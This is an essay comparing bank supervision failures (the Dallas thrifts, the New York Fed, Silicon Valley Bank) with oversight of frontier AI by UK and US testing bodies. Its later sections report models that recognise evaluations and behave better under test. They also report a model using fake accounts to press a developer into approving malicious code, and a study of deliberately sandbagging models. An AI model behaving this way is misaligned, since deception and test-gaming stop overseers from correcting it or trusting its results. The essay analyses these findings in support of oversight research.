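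The move makes a good natural experiment because the reasons for it were unrelated to the thrifts' condition. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same regulations, and measured how much the gap between the two groups changed after the move. Their main measure of risk was the share of assets in commercial property, land development and similar investments, which Congress had only recently opened to thrifts.

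After adjustment for local conditions, that share rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the Dallas district than elsewhere, and the difference passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21% faster. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they relied more on accounting devices. Without those devices, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to thrifts elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the loss of supervision caused 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion.

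Two comparisons suggest that falling oil prices don't explain the increase in risk-taking, even though the district included Texas and Louisiana. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which another office supervised. Commercial banks in the Dallas district, which answered to different supervisors, did not show the same increase in risk-taking.

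It is harder to say whether the thrifts responded to the loss of expertise or only to the loss of people. Two staffs oversaw thrifts at the time. Examiners employed from Washington checked accounts for technical compliance, but could not judge what a loan was worth or ask for corrections. The supervisors who resigned made those judgments and dealt with the thrifts' boards. Most of the examiners stayed, which is weak evidence that the loss of judgment mattered. But examinations per thrift also fell by 28%, and many were cut from several days to less than one, so oversight became less skilled and less extensive at the same time.

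The recovery offers better evidence. In early 1986 the other districts lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, who were trained but had no local knowledge. Their work made possible many enforcement actions and more than 500 criminal referrals, and the increase in risk-taking stopped. Evidently, generally competent examiners could stop it if there were enough of them and they had authority behind them. Kandrac and Schlusche think local knowledge might have helped further, since the gap narrowed in later years as the district's own recruits got to know their thrifts.

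### Banks near the top of their district

Most supervisors do not lose their staff suddenly, so Hirtle and colleagues looked for smaller differences in attention. Supervisors spend more time on risky banks, which can make close supervision look as if it causes trouble. To avoid this problem, the study uses the boundaries of the Fed's twelve districts, which date from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in New York had $2.6 trillion. A mid-sized bank can therefore be one of the most important in one district but get little attention in another.

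Hirtle and colleagues used confidential time records from 2006 to 2014 to show that roughly the five largest banks in each district received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. They matched each of these banks with two similar banks from other districts that ranked lower by size within their own districts, and compared results from 1991 to 2014.

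The banks that received more attention from supervisors had about 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, though this result is only just statistically significant. Their earnings were about 40% less volatile. The difference in risk was largest in bad years for the industry. They also grew as fast as the other banks and were as profitable, so the results do not support banks' frequent complaint that supervision holds back lending.

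The study has no measure of examiner quality, so it can't show whether the extra hours or better examiners made the difference. The authors expect Reserve Banks to assign more skilled examiners to their largest banks, in which case some of the apparent effect of hours is really an effect of skill. The matching also left out the very largest banks, because no lower-ranked banks were comparable to them, so the results may not hold for the institutions most likely to have resident teams.

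Both studies come from economists employed by the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in finding that supervision works. Their methods are careful, though, and the Dallas result especially would be hard to explain any other way. The studies show that banks behave differently when capable people watch them more, but not how much of an examiner's training is necessary or what happens when she finds a problem and her superiors hesitate.

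### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 Dudley asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to investigate why the New York Fed had missed so much before the financial crisis, and gave him unlimited access, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Dudley intended to keep the results private, but a commission of inquiry into the crisis later published them.

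Beim concluded that the examiners deferred too much to the banks and to their own superiors. They avoided contradicting their managers, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. They also depended on bankers' goodwill for information and feared that confrontation would make the bankers less forthcoming. One employee told Beim's team that capture was visible within three weeks on the job.

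Legal powers do not remove this dependence. An examiner can demand any document, but she has to know that it exists, and a friendly manager can save her weeks of searching. This is the information capture that von Knebel describes. An examiner who sits in the bank every day may be more exposed to it than one who visits twice a year. Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire experts who would speak up, and that it encourage them to do so.

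### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked on compliance at several banks, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of the specialists it recruited after the financial crisis. It assigned her to its team at Goldman Sachs, where she examined how the bank handled conflicts of interest among its clients and between clients and itself. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors disagreed. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

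Segarra sued in 2013, claiming that she had lost her job for refusing to change her findings. She had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released extracts in September 2014. In one, the team discusses a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander improve its capital position. The senior supervisor, Michael Silva, called it "legal but shady". After the team questioned Goldman about the deal at a meeting, a colleague suggested telling the bank not to mistake their curiosity for criticism, in case it stopped disclosing such things. Beim had described almost exactly this worry in 2009.

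The New York Fed rejected the allegations and said it had fired Segarra entirely because of her performance. Her colleagues thought she had overstated her finding, since Goldman did have policies on conflicts in its divisions. Goldman also said it had such policies, and that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there before she joined the Fed. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014, mainly because the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover breaches of advisory guidance. The court therefore never decided whether she was right about Goldman or why the Fed had fired her.

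The recordings are good evidence of how the team talked, but they are extracts from material that one party to a dispute collected, and they do not establish that Goldman's policy was inadequate. A supervisor also needs managers who will stop weak findings, because false alarms damage its credibility. Still, Segarra was the sort of recruit Beim had asked for, an outside specialist willing to disagree, but her expertise gave her no authority over a manager who interpreted the evidence differently.

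### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new deposit money into long-dated, government-backed bonds while interest rates were very low. These bonds almost never default, but they lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 76% of its face value if investors come to expect 4.5%. By September 2022, SVB's public accounts showed unrealised losses of about $16 billion on bonds it meant to hold to maturity, roughly as much as its entire equity.

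More than 90% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion, and California's banking regulator closed SVB the next morning.

The Fed published a review seven weeks later, along with many normally secret documents. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, wrote in the covering letter that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve (2023)). The table lists the main steps they did take. It draws on the review, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's letter to SVB's chief executive, *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), and GAO findings reproduced in News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

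| Date | What supervisors did | Position when SVB failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity | All six open after 16 months |
| 31 May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, internal audit and risk management | All three open |
| August 2022 | Lowered SVB's overall rating and began work on an enforcement action | Enforcement action unfinished |
| 15 November 2022 | Issued a finding on SVB's model of interest-rate risk | Open after less than four months |

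Supervisors therefore had plenty of information, and had recorded some of the weaknesses that later brought the bank down. In terms of the deterrence formula, they were fairly likely to detect a problem but unlikely to act on it. SVB's managers had little reason to hurry, because they could see that a finding led only to a plan and that the only consequence of a late plan was another meeting.

That account gives the examiners' judgment slightly too much credit. Of the 31 open findings in the Federal Reserve's list, 13 concerned information technology, data or security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that examination had come to resemble management consulting, and that supervisors needed to direct their attention better, not just be tougher. The list partly supports his argument,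 because weak password controls did not cause the run and a bank with 31 findings to address can start with the easy ones.

The Fed's review also found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable SVB had become as it grew. They knew about the poor liquidity planning but did too little about it, and they recognised the interest-rate problem late. More technical skill might have helped with the interest-rate risk, but by the autumn of 2022 anyone could have seen its scale by comparing two numbers in the public accounts.

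### Why the findings did not lead to action

Some of the delay came from the way the Fed sorts banks by size. SVB passed $100 billion in assets and moved to the large-bank programme in February 2021, but the new team took over only that July and had to start almost from scratch. Before then, supervisors had held back, partly because senior officials did not want them to impose large-bank standards early. The Fed had also cancelled examinations during the pandemic, while SVB was growing fastest.

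Staff told reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. In 2021 they warned SVB that an agreement on its computer systems was coming, then dropped the agreement because they thought policymakers would not support it. The review partly blamed this change in supervision on the approach of Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, who disputed the criticism. The Federal Reserve conceded that no formal policy had required staff to act this way and that the effect on SVB was hard to judge. Fed staff who had not directly supervised SVB wrote the review, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautions that they wrote quickly and with hindsight.

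Understaffing also contributed. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of US banks grew by 37% while the Fed's supervisory headcount fell by 3%, so each supervisor had about 41% more assets to watch, without adjusting for inflation. Staffing mattered more at Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after SVB. Fortune (2023) reported that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), Signature's main federal supervisor, blamed itself for having too few staff to supervise the bank adequately. SVB's supervisors in San Francisco had enough people to write 54 findings from 2019 onward, and more examiners might only have written more findings.

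Confidentiality was another reason for supervisors to avoid visible steps. Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed. Its directors do not supervise banks, but his position became awkward once officials began discussing lowering SVB's ratings. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), senior officials considered removing him but decided against it because his departure might reveal confidential information and signal that the bank was in decline.

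The Federal Reserve Board in Washington, which grades each Reserve Bank's work, noticed nothing wrong with the supervision of SVB. In 2022 it rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong", the top grade, and its staff praised the SVB team's "superior ability". The Board's staff were specialists with full access to the files, but they apparently judged how well the team examined the bank, not whether the bank had changed.

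### Fewer supervisors and narrower instructions

After the failure, Barr promised that supervisors would act faster and more firmly, but policy has since moved the other way. Michelle Bowman, who took over his post in June 2025, told staff that October that the Board's supervision and regulation division would shrink by about 30%, from nearly 500 people to about 350, by the end of 2026. The cut applies to the staff in Washington who set policy and oversee the Reserve Banks, not to the much larger group of examiners in the districts.

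In November 2025 the Fed published new principles that told examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on processes and documentation. The principles address the complaint about misdirected attention, and at SVB they might have led examiners to give interest-rate risk higher priority. They would have helped less with SVB's liquidity weaknesses, which examiners had already written up in 2021. If examiners have to show that a weakness threatens serious financial harm before they can insist on a fix, they may again wait for more evidence while a bank deteriorates.

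The Fed also loosened its rating system for large banks that month. A holding company used to lose its "well managed" status, and with it some freedom to expand, if the Fed rated any of three components deficient. Now it can keep that status with one such rating, unless the deficiency is severe. Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, opposed the change. In August 2022 the Fed had rated SVB's holding company deficient in one component, governance and controls, so under the new rule the company would have counted as well managed until the bank failed.

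## The UK AI Security Institute: expertise without legal powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models. Its staff have to ask for what they need, whereas bank examiners can demand a bank's files by law. No statute created the institute, and it has no power to obtain a model, delay a release or fine anyone. It has more than 100 technical specialists, and leading developers have usually let them test new models before release, although Anthropic released a model in September 2026 without doing so.

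### Building a technical staff

In early 2023 the UK government employed almost nobody who had worked on frontier models. It announced a £100 million taskforce that April and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair in June. Hogarth reported in September that he had found one full-time frontier AI researcher in the department, and that his recruits now had a combined 50 years of experience. In November, around the time of an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park, ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

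The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that some tests require secret national security knowledge that only governments hold. It also said that officials could not make good policy until they understood the technology better.

Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. The institute says its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Adam Beaumont, who ran the institute until Henry de Zoete became director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. People like Irving have contributory expertise, meaning they can do the technical work themselves, which few bank examiners have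 in banking.

Ordinary civil-service pay would not have attracted many of the institute's technical recruits. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, including a special allowance for technical skills on top of the civil-service salary. AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, so recruits presumably come for other reasons. The institute can offer early access to unreleased models, work that reaches ministers quickly, and priority use of national supercomputers.

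Hiring from the industry also risks what von Knebel calls cultural capture. A tester who used to work at OpenAI, and may want to return, has reasons to think well of it. But she knows how such a company trains its models and where its staff are likely to have cut corners.

### What the budget figures cover

Published figures for the institute's funding range from £66 million to more than £1.5 billion, mostly because they measure different things. The table draws on the institute's own account, Mint's *AI oversight*, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

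| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £66 million a year | The institute's annual funding |
| £240 million, granted in 2025 | Probably several years of that annual funding |
| £120 million, announced on 24 October 2026 | Additional investment in the institute |
| £500 million in the October 2026 Budget, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review | Testing of frontier AI, but also cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils |
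| More than £1.5 billion | National computing facilities that the institute shares with other users |

At £66 million a year, £240 million would last about 3.6 years, so the grant almost certainly covers several years. The effect of the new £120 million depends on how quickly the institute is allowed to spend it. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%. The £200 million is harder to reconcile with the other figures. It covers more purposes than the 2025 grant but is smaller, so it cannot include the whole grant.

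On any of these counts the institute is well funded for a body of its kind. *Mint* gives the equivalent US agency's budget as $10 million a year.

### What a pre-release test involves

Under voluntary agreements, developers give the institute access to models before public release. Testers set tasks for each model and compare its results with those of human experts. In chemistry and biology, they compare models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To see whether people might lose control of a model, they test it on simplified versions of AI research and self-replication (copying itself to other computers).

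Testers at the AI Security Institute measure a model's hacking skill partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to break into in many steps. Other staff attack the model's safeguards, looking for a universal jailbreak, a general way to make a model ignore its safety rules. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, but says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive.

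In May 2026 the institute reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the success rate on the first range could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The results also depend partly on how many tokens, the fragments of text that models process, the testers allow. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute measured its general trend with a limit of 2.5 million tokens but used up to 100 million in some experiments, and that newer models gained most from the higher limit. A model that fails under the lower limit may therefore succeed for an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

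Developers have acted on some of the institute's findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that testing with the UK and US bodies, including joint attacks on safeguards against biological misuse, made the company's products more secure. The UK testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes. OpenAI has an interest in advertising this cooperation, but the fixes would have been harder to make without people who knew how to break the safeguards.

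The institute has also measured whether safeguards are improving. Its testers once found a universal jailbreak in minutes, but needed several hours for a later generation of models. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers still got round the safeguards of every system they tried. The companies' own safety teams were presumably responsible for much of the improvement, so the 40-fold figure does not measure the institute's influence.

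### The model that did not arrive

Voluntary access had been incomplete from early on. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to this at Bletchley (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the next government to name the companies responsible.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to approved organisations. The *Financial Times* reported that the institute had not received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have had Mythos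 and another Anthropic model, Fable, before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

De Zoete confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release that month.

Later in September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. As reported, the request would only delay the institute's testing, though some headlines suggested that Washington had shut the institute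 out.

Anthropic's reasons are uncertain. Some officials in London suspected that it had acted at Washington's request, but they had no confirmation and the company declined to comment, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the *Financial Times* report. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a US official told Politico that prior US review had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Astra, unless US authorities had already finished reviewing it.

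On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026)). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Testing had therefore resumed or had never wholly stopped, but Narayan's announcement does not establish that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

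Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He said a recent summit with King Charles had helped secure the breakthrough. The institute regained access through diplomacy, with the same expertise in October as it had in September.

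### Warnings to ministers

Ministers have generally paid attention to the institute. In April 2026 it found that Mythos was substantially better at cyber attacks than any model it had tested before (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). That month two ministers warned companies that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare skills (Kendall and Jarvis, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, 2026).

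On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had the letter published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. AI companies already use their models to help make the next ones, and the directors thought the prospect of doing this without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

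Their main conclusion was more tentative. They said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this sentence, including its caveat, to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He then said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. His office's news release repeated this warning but left out the words "highly uncertain".

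The institute has better evidence about AI capabilities than about control. In late 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by early 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The change raises growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. But "highly uncertain" was a fair description of the directors' claim, which compares the rate of progress in capabilities with the rate of progress in overseeing AI. Nobody has a similar measure of the second rate. The time needed to find a jailbreak had improved a great deal, but it covers only a small part of oversight. Cyber tasks are also an indirect guide to whether models can do AI research.

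Burnham responded with a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a proposed international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He wanted people to be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers to be open about risks, and independent experts to check how developers managed those risks. He also offered the institute's help to other countries. He asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, but he did not announce any power to make them do so.

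The letter was probably not the only reason for this response. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. A cyber attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week, and he said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. The institute could at least give him a technical judgment from people who did not work for the companies.

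### Parliament's access to the institute

The institute also has to answer to people who know less than its staff do. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until that week, when the institute proposed a date during the parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and asked for a reply by 15 September.

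The dispute was about scheduling, and the institute had not refused to appear. But if the institute keeps some of its methods secret, members of parliament have few ways to judge its work other than questioning its staff. Secrecy also makes bank examiners hard to judge.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes from de Zoete's reply to Byrne's letter, in which he acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1. No rule had required the institute to tell Parliament. Rost had already identified this gap, although he rated the institute's accountability "adequate" because it publishes much of its work and answers to a parliamentary committee.

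### A statutory footing

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill that would put the institute on a statutory footing. A statute could establish only the institute's existence, remit and independence, or it could also give the institute powers over companies. The US National Transportation Safety Board has no power to regulate Boeing or the FAA, but it could still criticise them.

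The main argument for fixing the institute's remit in law is that ministers can currently change it as they like. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He said its staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias. "They are not politicians", he added, calling them scientists studying the most serious risks. Narrowing the work may have been sensible, but another minister could as easily tell the institute to stop studying loss of control.

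The case for legal powers rests on what happened in 2024 and again with Mythos 5.1. Rost rates the institute as "failing" at corrigibility, by which he means the power to correct or halt what it oversees. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) cites Labour's manifesto promise of binding rules for the companies making the most powerful models, and proposes the institute as the regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a regulator that licenses developers, and says the government has already promised the institute a statutory footing.

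Supporters of keeping the institute as a research body can point to what companies show it voluntarily. The institute says its close work with developers gives it privileged access to how they build their models, and De Zoete attributes its access to "trusted relationships". A company that expects its answers to lead to a fine will have lawyers check them first, and an engineer who would have described a half-understood problem over the phone may say nothing. The New York Fed's experience supports part of this argument, because its examiners depended on bankers' goodwill even though they had legal powers. But that dependence also made them deferential, and the institute has even more to lose, since a company can withdraw its models altogether.

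A UK statute would also have limited reach. Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so Britain could not have threatened to keep it off the market. If US law forbade the export of a model, the company could not obey a British order to hand it over without breaking US law. Legal powers would work better on models that companies want to sell in Britain, which include most of the models British people use.

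In November 2026 the Commons committee on business and science proposed that ministers decide what risks society should accept, the institute provide technical evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit a release. It would need some technical staff to use the institute's evidence well, and might compete with the institute to hire them.

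Keeping the institute separate from the regulator would only partly preserve companies' trust. If a bad result from the institute can lead the regulator to halt a release, a developer will be almost as guarded with the institute as with the regulator. Parliament could reduce the problem by giving the regulator its own right to obtain models and setting rules for what the institute may share with it, much as US law protects the privileged documents that banks show to examiners.

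The government had not committed to any of this by October. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

### When a model can recognise the test

If overseers become unable to judge what they are shown, as Rost fears, legal powers and more staff will not be enough. He calls the missing condition "cognitive comparability". Interactional expertise also helps only if the practitioner being questioned understands the work. If the company's own engineers do not know how a model will behave in use, an official cannot find out by questioning them, however skilfully.

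Rost cites evidence that models can recognise when they are being evaluated, with accuracy of up to 80%, and change how they behave. A model that does so can pass a test it would fail if it thought nobody was evaluating it. He adds that tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. He thinks access to the model's internal numbers and training records does not solve the problem. The institute has also found that models outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, so its examiners may not recognise every dangerous answer.

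An illustrative calculation shows how much weaker a test becomes when models can recognise it. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that a test exposes a dangerous model 90% of the time if the model does not recognise it. Suppose also that dangerous models recognise four tests in five and behave well in those.

| Testing | Dangerous models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
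|---|---|---|
| One test, never recognised | 10% | 1.1% |
| One test, recognised four times in five | 82% | 8.4% |
| Ten tests, each recognised four times in five | 14% | 1.5% |

Before any test, the chance that a model is dangerous is 10%. When models can recognise the test, a pass provides little reassurance, lowering this only to 8.4%. A failure is as informative as it would be if models couldn't recognise the test. Ten tests restore most of the lost value, provided the model's chance of recognising each one is independent of the others. But a model that recognises one of the institute's tests may recognise them all, because the same people wrote them with the same software. Making the tests more varied may therefore help more than adding more of them.

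The institute's experience supports part of Rost's argument. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during one of the institute's evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. But their specialists disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models detecting that they were being tested. The two explanations have opposite implications for safety.

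The same episode shows that tests still find problems, since the institute saw Mythos 5 misbehave during an evaluation. It also shows that testing can itself be dangerous, because the model evidently reached somebody outside the experiment.

The institute has studied deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, more directly. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), its researchers and outside colleagues split into two teams. One altered several language models so that some of them hid their abilities during tests, and the other tried to identify which, but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on a model's answers failed when the model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on a single correct example of the task consistently brought out the hidden ability. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so using it to detect sandbagging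 would produce false alarms.

These models hid their abilities because researchers had trained them to, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary models do. It does suggest examiners who can retrain a model can recover some of what it conceals. Retraining takes contributory expertise and much deeper access than a customer has. A company might refuse that access, so legal powers could matter more as models get better at recognising tests.

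Besides testing models, overseers can gather evidence by examining records of how a model behaved in real use, requiring companies to report incidents, and protecting employees who raise concerns. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old training and evaluation runs. Some companies have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. These methods reveal harm only after a model has begun to act, which is too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

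Rost's comparison of six oversight arrangements cannot show that capability gaps cause oversight to fail. As he acknowledges, the arrangements for the most capable systems also tend to be voluntary, and he made all the ratings himself. The institute's grade is "failing" because it has no power to correct or stop a model, and that would be true even if its staff understood the model perfectly.

Anthropic's researchers face the same problem as officials. They have contributory expertise and full access to their own models, but they still have to infer from behaviour whether training worked. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, hiring better examiners will not settle the question, and somebody has to decide what to do in the meantime. The Commons committee would leave ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, and would require developers to substantiate their safety claims. Under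 that rule, a developer could not justify a release with a clean test result alone if the model might have passed only because it recognised the test.

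## The US testing centre and the June 2026 halt of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take a frontier model off the market, which the UK's institute has no power to do. The Commerce Department, which also runs the government's main AI testing centre, issued the order under an export law. The centre's work seems to have had little influence on the decision. That year the centre lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish.

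### A small centre with three names

After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

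The centre continued to test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among its partners. The centre's staff study, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Trump they also measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. In May 2026 they estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

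The centre took its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies in an executive order of 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute and imposes nothing on private companies.

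Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computing. The loan covers two years, so the centre has about $15 million for 2026. Transformer puts this at just over a sixth of the budget of the centre's UK counterpart. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives a lower figure, about an eighth, mainly because it doesn't count the loan.

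The centre has less than a third as many staff as the UK institute, but people in the field think highly of them. In mid-2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has a much larger budget. It wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, an increase almost 18 times the centre's annual appropriation.

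### The order of 12 June

Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. In February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Officials had 60 days to design the process, so it was not yet running when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

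Fable and Mythos were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the White House that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, a Hindustan Times article relaying a Politico report, cites an unnamed person as saying the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Anthropic later confirmed, without mentioning Jassy, that the government's concern came from a report by Amazon researchers.

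Officials spent much of the next day, a Friday, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names the main participants as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked developers to withhold models from the UK institute. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, and three White House aides joined parts of the discussions, but none of the participants it lists worked for the testing centre.

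Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on three calls that the flaw was narrow. The order reached the company at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

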